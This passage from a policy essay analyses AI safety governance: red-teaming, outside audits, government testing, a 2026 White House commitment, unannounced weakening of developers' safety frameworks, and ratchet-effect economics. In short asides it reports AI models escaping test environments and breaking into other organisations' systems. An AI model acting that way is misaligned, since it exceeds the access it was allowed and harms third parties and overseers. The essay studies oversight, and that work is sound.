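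The results for red-teaming itself are less clear. Wang and colleagues list every indicator that at least 14 of the 16 companies met and every one that three or fewer met. Internal and external red-teaming are on neither list, so between 4 and 13 companies had documented each. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented tests in all the risk areas they had promised to cover.

### Three practices that share a name

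In internal red-teaming, the developer's own staff attack the model. In invited outside testing, the developer chooses outsiders, gives them access and usually sets the terms. In an independent audit, an outside body checks the company's claims and conduct against a standard, using confidential records as well as the model. People often use "red-teaming" for both internal and invited testing, and "external testing" for both invited testing and audits, so a company can easily promise one practice and deliver another.

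Suppose a developer reports that its model gives no useful help with nerve agents. Its red team will have tried to get such help, and an invited chemist might have spent two weeks trying too. An auditor would also ask whether they tested the version that went on sale, who chose the tests, and what the company did about any bad results.

The three tests of a de facto standard give a different answer for each practice.

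| Practice | How many developers follow it? | Must a developer explain its absence? | Do outsiders judge developers by it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | Most frontier developers, with varying coverage | Yes | Yes, including in lawsuits |
| Invited outside testing | Several frontier developers, with varying access | Increasingly | Yes, mainly journalists, campaigners and legislators |
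| Independent audit | Few; six companies have promised to hire auditors | Barely, until September 2026 | Only recently |

Internal red-teaming is the clearest de facto standard of the three. A critic of Google's short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro objected that it lacked details about red-teaming, and one lawsuit accuses OpenAI of rushing its safety tests. OpenAI may dispute that accusation, but it is unlikely to argue that developers need not test at all.

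Outside testing is nearly as well established. Google responded to criticism of the same model card partly by pointing to its outside testers, which it would not have done if it saw no need for them. But the expectation was loose enough that Google could meet it with a test that began after the model's release.

Before September 2026, audits did not meet any of the tests for an expected practice. Nearly all developers lacked an auditor, and few people asked them why.

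Internal testing has spread furthest partly because it leaves the company in control. That is also its main weakness, because employees can find a problem without having the power to delay a launch. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that, according to The New York Times, OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the models broke into Hugging Face.

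### Is red-teaming really one practice?

Feffer and colleagues argued in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that the term "red-teaming" covers too many activities to mean much. They compared published exercises and found that these differed in their purpose, targets, testers and resources, and in what happened to the results. They warned that treating red-teaming as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater".

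The scale of testing alone affects whether a red team finds a problem. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one of every 10,000 conversations on some subject. A team that samples 1,000 conversations at random has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it, while a team that samples 30,000 has about a 95 percent chance. If neither team saw it, both could truthfully report that they had red-teamed the model and found nothing. Skilled attackers do better than random sampling, but a reader can't tell how much better without knowing who the attackers were and how long they had.

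Outside testing varies just as much. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who give testers confidential access usually do so under one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can strongly influence when the test happens, what it covers and whether the results are published. Readers often cannot tell whether a bad finding was softened or withheld.

Defenders reasonably reply that different risks require different methods. A biologist checking laboratory instructions, for example, should not follow the same procedure as a hacker looking for a jailbreak. The companies' 2023 commitments also described red-teaming as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and a rigid standard written that year would probably be out of date by now. Even Feffer and colleagues accepted that red-teaming was valuable as a broad idea and might work well in private.

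These replies justify variety in methods better than variety in reporting. A developer could let testers work however they liked and still publish how many there were, how long they had, which version they attacked and what they were not allowed to do. If all developers published those four facts, outsiders could at least tell a serious exercise from a token one. Nearly every company can say "we red-teamed the model", so without those facts the claim hardly distinguishes between them.

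More testing also carries risks. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents during testing. Developers need to contain a model before testing whether it can hack, and a small company that copies the leaders' tests might not be able to match their containment.

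### Testing by governments

Government testers have an advantage over private ones for some dangers, such as nuclear weapons, because the people who know most about them cannot discuss them with an AI company's contractors. Government testers also don't depend on developers for income. Britain set up a testing institute in 2023, and the United States followed. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the American institute access to their models for risk assessments. Late that year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

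At that point government testing was still unusual. Wang and colleagues found that only two of 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had shown that they shared confidential information with the government. In 2026 the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, extended its agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new administration had ended the previous president's executive order on AI but continued the testing. Since it could have dropped the practice, this is better evidence of a lasting norm than the number of companies involved.

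A White House executive order in early June 2026 then set up a more general, voluntary framework under which companies can submit their models for government testing up to 30 days before public release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order is aimed at models with strong hacking abilities and gives the government no power to approve or block a launch. Officials went through the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August, according to Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026).

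The same post describes the threshold for testing as classified. There is good reason for the secrecy, since a public threshold could reveal to adversaries what the government is worried about, but it also makes the practice much harder to turn into a de facto standard. Anyone can see that a model card is missing, but if a company skips a government test, outsiders can't tell whether its model was above the threshold, so they don't know whether to ask for an explanation.

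Thirty days is also too short for some tests. Government testers could run automated hacking tests in that time, but not a long laboratory trial like the one Anthropic supported to measure biological risk.

### What an audit would add

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Fortune (2026) describes it as a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI and works on standards for them. Its founding proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, has 48 authors, though not all of them endorse every part of it.

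Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models. A model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it, for example if thieves copy it or staff give it too much access to internal systems. Tests of the public product would miss both. The proposed audits would therefore cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would check the company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

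The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies. First-level auditors can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system, while second-level auditors assess risks across the company. In the nerve-agent example, a first-level auditor might have to accept the company's word that the version it supplied was the one on sale. A second-level auditor would be more likely to check this against the company's records. The two higher levels are not yet feasible.

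An accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks because developers constantly update their models and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when an assumption stops being true. They also recommend combining occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, with automated monitoring of the product and extra reviews after a serious incident or a new release.

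The proposal gives equal weight to the auditors' independence. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, and an auditor who hopes to work for the company later may be reluctant to offend it. Its remedies include disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and new ways of paying for audits. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial auditors in the United States. Several of its authors work for organisations that test AI systems or certify products. These organisations would gain business if audits became common, but stricter supervision would also limit what they could do.

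Auditors need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot involving AVERI and Google in which the company could not see the evaluator's prompts. Developers can therefore no longer easily argue that such secrecy is technically impossible. However, the pilot dealt with one kind of access and does not show that an auditor could inspect a company's training records or internal decisions on similar terms.

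Two other obstacles may be harder to remove. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Also, not everyone trusts the people qualified to do the work. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded research on AI risk. Excluding these evaluators would shrink an already small field.

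### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page agreement at the White House. Its official name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, though some reports call it an accord on "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.

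Mascellino lists its four points. First, each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls to stop them from hacking into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all of them and make sure someone fixes the problems they find.

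Having testers report to independent directors on the company's board resembles the way large companies check their finances. It addresses the weakness of internal red-teaming, because warnings that reach these directors are harder to ignore than warnings that go only to the manager in charge of the launch. But since the reports stay with the company's own board, an outsider who wants to know whether a model is safe may learn only that an audit took place.

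The agreement is voluntary and has no announced enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. But the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law over time. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the agreement a start.

Opinions on the agreement differed mainly over whether to trust the companies. In Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said the agreement was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, argued that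 only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the agreement "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered.

Professional auditors complained more specifically that the agreement did not set rules for them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. A second auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Desai's firm sells AI audits, and both auditors would benefit from rules that kept cheaper rivals out. Still, they are probably right that a company in a hurry has little reason to pay for a thorough audit if any audit satisfies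 the commitment.

Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. The third point is the main exception. Six companies have now voluntarily promised to do something that California and New York decided not to require, and to do it sooner than Illinois requires.

At first the agreement had no deadlines. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, started work in October and told companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the White House published dates that the task force had agreed with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor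 and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee.

The dates make the commitment much easier to check. A reporter can ask all six companies on 1 January whether they have hired an auditor, and any company that has not will have to explain why. Nearly half the companies that promised a safety framework at Seoul did not produce one, but hiring an auditor is quicker and these six are under closer scrutiny, so most will probably hire one in time. However, the commitment sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. They will also start work before the companies have to settle the standards for the controls being audited, and the companies will write those standards themselves.

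### A standards authority run by the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that could supply common standards. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that the three companies were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

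Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. In late September, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. That may be too late for the first audits, since the six signatories must choose their auditors by 31 December.

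The founders are copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But most brokers have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it and approves its rules. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. They now plan to go ahead without that oversight, and nobody has said what powers the new body would have over a company that ignored its standards.

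Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to letting those companies write them. Cohere has an obvious interest here, because it might find common standards expensive to meet. It is much smaller than the three founders and scored lowest of twelve companies in SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks. The concern is still legitimate, because the fixed costs of testing weigh most heavily on small companies, and the founders already do a lot of testing. The founders could reduce the burden by offering shared tests at prices based on revenue. Giving smaller companies and outside experts seats on the board would also make it harder for the founders to set standards that mainly suited themselves.

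## Do companies weaken practices that have already become expected?

Companies often weaken the promises in their safety frameworks while keeping the frameworks, so counting the companies that have one misses most of the change. Comparing each version of a framework with the one before it gives better evidence.

### What 710 commitments show

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, including files that companies had replaced without changing the version number. It traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that had issued more than one version. It counted as a commitment any statement that the company would, might or already did follow a practice.

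Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a section of recommendations. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or the consequences of a bad result. Rewording did not count.

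The 75 percent figure covers only existing commitments that changed. Of the roughly 540 commitments in the earlier versions, companies left about 230 unchanged, weakened or removed about 230, and strengthened just under 80. They also added 173 new ones. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings and removals would make up 48 percent of all material changes. But these counts can't show whether a framework became weaker overall, because they give equal weight to a new promise to publish a report and a lost promise to stop training a dangerous model.

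| Company | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Changes not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 103 | 14 | 48 | 62% |
| OpenAI | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind | 23 | 17 | 19 | 63% |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

The study's figures for the number of strengthenings differ by one. Anthropic's totals are high partly because its policy contains many commitments and Zhu traced two large revisions of it. Meta strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened, and it added the most new ones.

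Some of the changes make a promise harder to test. Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI progress, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020 to 2024. It deleted the number and the dates, though its announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions. xAI had promised to keep its models' dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK, and replaced this with a general statement about acceptable risk. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a file that had the same version number but no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones.

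Not every weakening makes a model more dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval had kept staff running tests when they could have been improving them. The change would count as a weakening in a study like Zhu's, but it may have led to better testing.

### Which changes companies announce

Zhu also checked whether a reader of the company's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn about each material change. The account could announce the change and its direction, announce it partly by naming the subject but not the direction, or not identify it at all. The share that goes unannounced, which Zhu calls the silent revision rate, has a strict and a lenient form:

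strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contains 86 material changes from the previous version. In its account of the changes, the company announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not identify 27. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is therefore 67 percent (58 of 86). The lenient rate, which counts only the changes the company did not identify, is 31 percent (27 of 86).

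Across the eight revisions that came with an account, the strict rate was 64 percent and the lenient rate 30 percent. For about a third of the changes, readers could tell which area had changed but not how. Microsoft, for example, mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework reviews in its changelog, but did not say that it had gone from discussing improvements every six months to every twelve.

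On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings went unannounced, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. Companies were therefore about as likely to leave out a weakening entirely as a strengthening, but they more often mentioned a weakening without making clear that it was one.

Zhu considers two explanations. The first is that the people who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook the individual promises that changed. That would explain why so much goes unannounced, but not why weakenings are harder to spot. The second is the gap between appearance and practice that Meyer and Rowan described, in which an organisation advertises what it adds and says less about what it loosens. The evidence for the second is fairly thin because it depends on the strict reading. Zhu does not claim that any company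 meant to hide a change.

The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human who coded the commitments. Claude models, which are made by Anthropic, one of the companies studied, did the first round and the repeat checks. Zhu, who had written the rules and knew the hypothesis, settled the disagreements. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty and found similar shares of weakening (77 and 78 percent, against 85 percent in Zhu's codes for the same sample). They agreed much less with Zhu on whether a company had announced a change. Rechecking also cut the lenient rate from 53 percent to 30, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. The finding that most changes weaken a commitment is therefore much more reliable than the lenient rate.

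There is also no comparison with other industries, so nobody knows whether 64 percent is unusually high.

### How a weaker promise becomes the baseline

An auditor usually checks a company's conduct against its current framework. Suppose a company promises outside testing of every major model, then changes this to outside testing "where feasible". The next year it releases ten major models and has outsiders test six. It would have broken the original promise four times, but it may have kept the revised one. An auditor who has read only the revised text will report that the company complied, and next year's auditor will start from the same text.

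Zhu says an auditor in this position accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline. This problem matters for Illinois's audits, which will check companies against their own frameworks, and for the auditors that six developers have agreed to hire. Those auditors could avoid it by asking for the previous version of the framework and listing what has changed.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how a similar drift can happen inside a company without anyone acting in bad faith. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly recorded damage to the seals in its booster rockets. Each flight that survived made the next easier to approve, until the people urging caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe. An AI developer could similarly treat each release without a disaster as evidence that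 a demanding test was unnecessary. Without a mature standard, it would probably compare itself with its competitors, which may be drifting too.

The comparison is limited because Barkett and colleagues chose three cases that ended in disaster or came close. The cases show how drift works, but not how often it does serious harm. Still, they suggest why reading only the current rules is dangerous, since an organisation can loosen its rules and then follow them fully.

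Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and say whether each change strengthens or weakens the commitment. California already requires a justification for material changes, and the EU code requires a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed, but a vague summary can satisfy both. A redline, a copy with every edit marked, would help too. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its redline showed all five material changes, while its written summaries clearly described only three. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision.

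### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pausing training or delaying releases whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures those models required. In a later version, the company still promised to pause training if a model needed stronger security than it had, and in some circumstances to delete a model's weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed these promises.

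The company kept the safeguards it had already built and promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including the classifiers that block help with biological and chemical weapons. But it loosened its promises about future safeguards. For more dangerous models, it had required security strong enough to resist many state-backed thieves, and it changed that requirement to a recommendation for the whole industry.

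Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately get a worse result than they could by cooperating. It argued that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. A pause by a careful company could therefore leave the world less safe.

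This argument is plausible, but it depends on how competitors respond and how long the pause lasts. A company that stops for three weeks may lose little. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen. Any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can use the same argument. If they all do, none will pause, even if each would prefer an industry-wide pause to continuing.

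The old policy was also less absolute than it seemed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also have had to press the US government to regulate. As they explain it, Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could relax if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts with looser requirements and tightens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

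This is a large change for the spread of safety practices. An early adopter is useful because it acts before others do, and a company that waits for its rivals to adopt a stronger safeguard cannot show them that the safeguard is feasible.

Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about version 3.0, but became more positive as they studied it. They thought it better to admit a constraint than to keep a promise Anthropic would not honour, and they valued the new risk reports, which also cover some models that only staff can use. Their main worries were that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use its decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding similar transparency. They also argued that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff, and that it should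 push harder for regulation if the problem really is collective action.

There is little sign so far that other companies have followed Anthropic. In the 2026 revisions Zhu traced, these companies weakened 61 of the 102 existing commitments they changed (60 percent), compared with 76 percent in earlier revisions. But they may have drafted some of the 2026 revisions before they saw Anthropic's, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

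### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics say Anthropic weakened a practice that had already become expected. It had called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people took that to mean Anthropic would pause on its own if necessary, and some say employees had told them so. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic did not correct that impression.

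Anthropic's defenders can point to the footnote and to the company's repeated description of the policy as a living document. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called the commitments to pause "implied", but acknowledged that moving away from them was the biggest change in the new version. Others reply that the commitments were stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

Both sides are partly right. The old policy allowed Anthropic to change course, so the company did not clearly break its own rules. But it benefited when people believed it had made a firmer promise, and then it did not do what they expected. A de facto standard consists of what others expect, so failing to meet that expectation damages the standard even if the written policy allowed it. Fewer people will probably believe the next company that promises a pause.

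The promise had arguably begun to weaken earlier. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic said it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not immediately apply the required safeguards. Zhu classifies this as an unannounced weakening of the original promise to pause, but Anthropic said in its changelog that it was maintaining its commitment. Anthropic's defence is reasonable because the temporary measures had to provide the same level of assurance as the safeguards they replaced.

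Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Some changes restored a little of what it had removed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider" pausing in situations its specific commitments do not cover. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can now demand an outside review of a risk report. Another change reduced openness within the company, as Anthropic now has to share the complete reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

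### Two clauses about competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down how a competitor's conduct could change their own. A clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case where a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI rigorously confirms this, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI mentioned the clause in its changelog and its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

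Appendix A of Anthropic's policy includes a clause that could strengthen safeguards rather than weaken them. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match or exceed it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

| What a rival does | OpenAI's 2025 clause | Anthropic's Appendix A |
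|---|---|---|
| Adopts a better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match | Does not apply | Significant effort to match it, with no required delay |
| Adopts a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic much more | Does not apply | No specific duty to match it |
| Releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards | May lower its requirements, but must stay above the rival | No specific permission to lower existing safeguards |

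Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and both companies are at 80. If a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 50, OpenAI could drop as low as 51, provided it met the other conditions. If every company had the same clause, they could all end up just above the weakest developer. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it may not, because once a dangerous model is widely available, each further company can argue that it adds little risk, even if the combined increase is large.

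If a rival instead moves to 90 at a reasonable cost, Anthropic has to try to reach 90, and OpenAI's clause has no effect. OpenAI could still copy the improvement, as it has before. Its 2025 framework says its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic's clause is closer to a ratchet, but it applies only when there is strong evidence that the safeguard exists and works. A rival that keeps its methods secret, or publishes too little detail to estimate the safeguard's cost, will not trigger it. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the improvement is significant, whether the cost is comparable and how much effort is enough.

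Appendix A contains two stricter commitments that can require a delay. The first applies if Anthropic has a clear lead in developing an extremely capable model, roughly one that could automate AI research. The second applies if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and it requires Anthropic to match their overall level of protection before going ahead. If four out of five competitors meet that standard and the fifth does not, the second commitment does not apply.

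A careless rival could also influence Anthropic less directly. The company may justify going ahead with a risky model partly by arguing that the model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the risk report. The report must also discuss competitors and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. OpenAI's clause is stricter in one respect, because it requires the company to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

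### When OpenAI slowed down

In August 2026 a published commitment did affect a leading developer's plans. Under its framework, OpenAI will halt further development if a model reaches a "critical" level of hacking ability, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) that the company had announced it could not rule out this level for its upcoming model Astra, and that it had paused some work and slowed the model down. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

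This weakens the assumption that no developer will slow down alone. OpenAI slowed down during intense competition, under a framework that left the final decision to its own leaders. But *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. That recent, embarrassing breach gave the company good reasons to be careful whatever its framework required.

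Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. The new version could be stricter or looser, and it might drop the clause about competitors.

A company can also weaken a practice without editing its framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, comparing documents would not reveal that a company had cut the staff who carry out its commitments.

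### What makes going back costly

A firm has less reason to drop a practice if it has already spent money on it that it can't recover. In the earlier example of six firms, the leader's departure led the firm with a private benefit of 2 to leave as well, because with four other adopters its total benefit was 6 and its cost was 8. If it had already spent a quarter of that cost and could not get it back, stopping would save only 6. The firm would then no longer gain by leaving, and the collapse would not begin.

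Version 3.0 fits this pattern. Anthropic kept the classifiers and security controls it had already paid for, and loosened promises about protections it had not yet built. Past spending is a weaker reason to keep a practice that is expensive to run. Anthropic's newer classifiers cost so little to run that removing them would save almost nothing. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs, according to Constantin's August report on the rewrite. At that rate, dropping it would save $20 million for every $100 million of computing, which would give OpenAI a financial reason to drop it every year.

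Contracts can hold a practice in place more firmly than safety frameworks can, because changing a contract takes the other party's consent. The payment card industry's contracts kept password rules in force long after researchers had discredited them. Outsiders have no such veto over safety frameworks. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides, although a board committee can reverse the decision. If a large customer wrote a safeguard into its contract, the developer would need that customer's agreement to remove it.

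The law holds companies to the minimum it specifies, but it can also make it easier for them to weaken their practices. Microsoft said it had moved from reviewing its framework every six months to every twelve "to align with regulatory obligations". The EU code requires a review at least every twelve months, so Microsoft appears to have settled at the legal minimum. Anthropic's separate framework for complying with California's law has followed its voluntary policy. In July 2026 the company changed one of the danger thresholds in that framework to match version 3.4 of the policy. By the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had also withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site hosting them, so readers could see its list of changes but could not check it.

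Reputation is probably the strongest restraint on companies weakening their voluntary promises, but it works only if people notice the change. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped the pause and attracted a lot of criticism. Meta openly stated that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a clause that gives it much more discretion over outside testing, but none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change. If companies can avoid criticism by staying silent, they have a reason to say little when they loosen a promise. Outside monitoring can weaken that incentive. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, so a reporter can ask a company about a change that its changelog left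 out.

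## Why might a company avoid showing that a stronger measure works?

A company that shows a stronger safety measure works may soon have to adopt it. Economists call the temptation to hold back for this reason the ratchet effect, and first studied it in planned economies. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described the use of current performance to set future targets as "an almost universal feature of economic planning". A factory manager who beat this year's target earned a reward but faced a harder target later, and had to weigh one against the other.

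People also use "ratchet" for the process in which each adoption of a safety practice raises what others expect. The planners' ratchet effect hinders that process, because a company may be less willing to show that a stronger measure works the more reliably doing so leads to a requirement.

### Hiding ability from a planner

*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a planner and a firm that deal with each other twice. Only the firm knows whether it is more or less productive. The planner offers a fixed payment plus a bonus for each unit produced, observes the output, and then sets new terms. If a more productive firm produces as much as it profitably can, the planner learns that it is more productive and sets terms that leave it no surplus in the second period. If it copies the lower output of a less productive firm, it loses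 some profit in the first period but keeps some in the second.

The firm hides its ability when pretending to lack it costs less than the firm will gain later. The planner can make pretending more expensive by raising the first bonus. In a version of the model where production costs rise with the square of output, doubling the bonus quadruples the cost of pretending. If the bonus is too low, both kinds of firm produce the same amount, and an outsider could wrongly conclude that neither can do better.

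The planner would do better to promise in advance how the terms will change, but Freixas and colleagues give several reasons why planners rarely do. The promise may not be credible, a successor may ignore it, and it is hard to specify a response to everything the planner might learn. AI companies have the same problem with legislators, who cannot bind the next legislature. Journalists and customers give them even less assurance, because they never promised to keep their expectations the same.

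### How the answer can flip

Suppose a firm gains 3 for each unit of safety it demonstrates this year, perhaps through good publicity. A share s of what it demonstrates then becomes compulsory, and each compulsory unit costs the firm 2 in each of the next three years. Ignoring discounting, each unit demonstrated costs the firm 6s in total, so it demonstrates safety only if s is below one half.

Now suppose the requirement costs the firm's rivals more than it costs the firm, which lets the firm win some of their customers. If this is worth g per compulsory unit per year, the firm's net gain is

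3 + 3gs − 6s

| Share that becomes compulsory (s) | No gain from rivals' costs | g = 1 | g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 0.8 | −1.8 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 4.5 |

When s is 0.8, a firm that gains nothing from its rivals' costs does not show that a stronger measure works, but a modest advantage over them is enough to make it do so. If g is above 2, the firm prefers a regulator who turns more of its demonstration into law.

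Puller found a similar reversal in simulations of a regulator who can revise a standard after seeing what firms have invented. A monopolist facing this regulator did not innovate at all, and regulation achieved 83 percent of the possible gain in welfare. It achieved 98 percent if the regulator could commit to a standard in advance. With two competing firms, it achieved 99 percent even without a commitment, because a firm that held back risked its rival innovating and the regulator then raising the standard. This benefit of competition disappeared when the firms could easily copy each other.

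### Evidence from polluting industries

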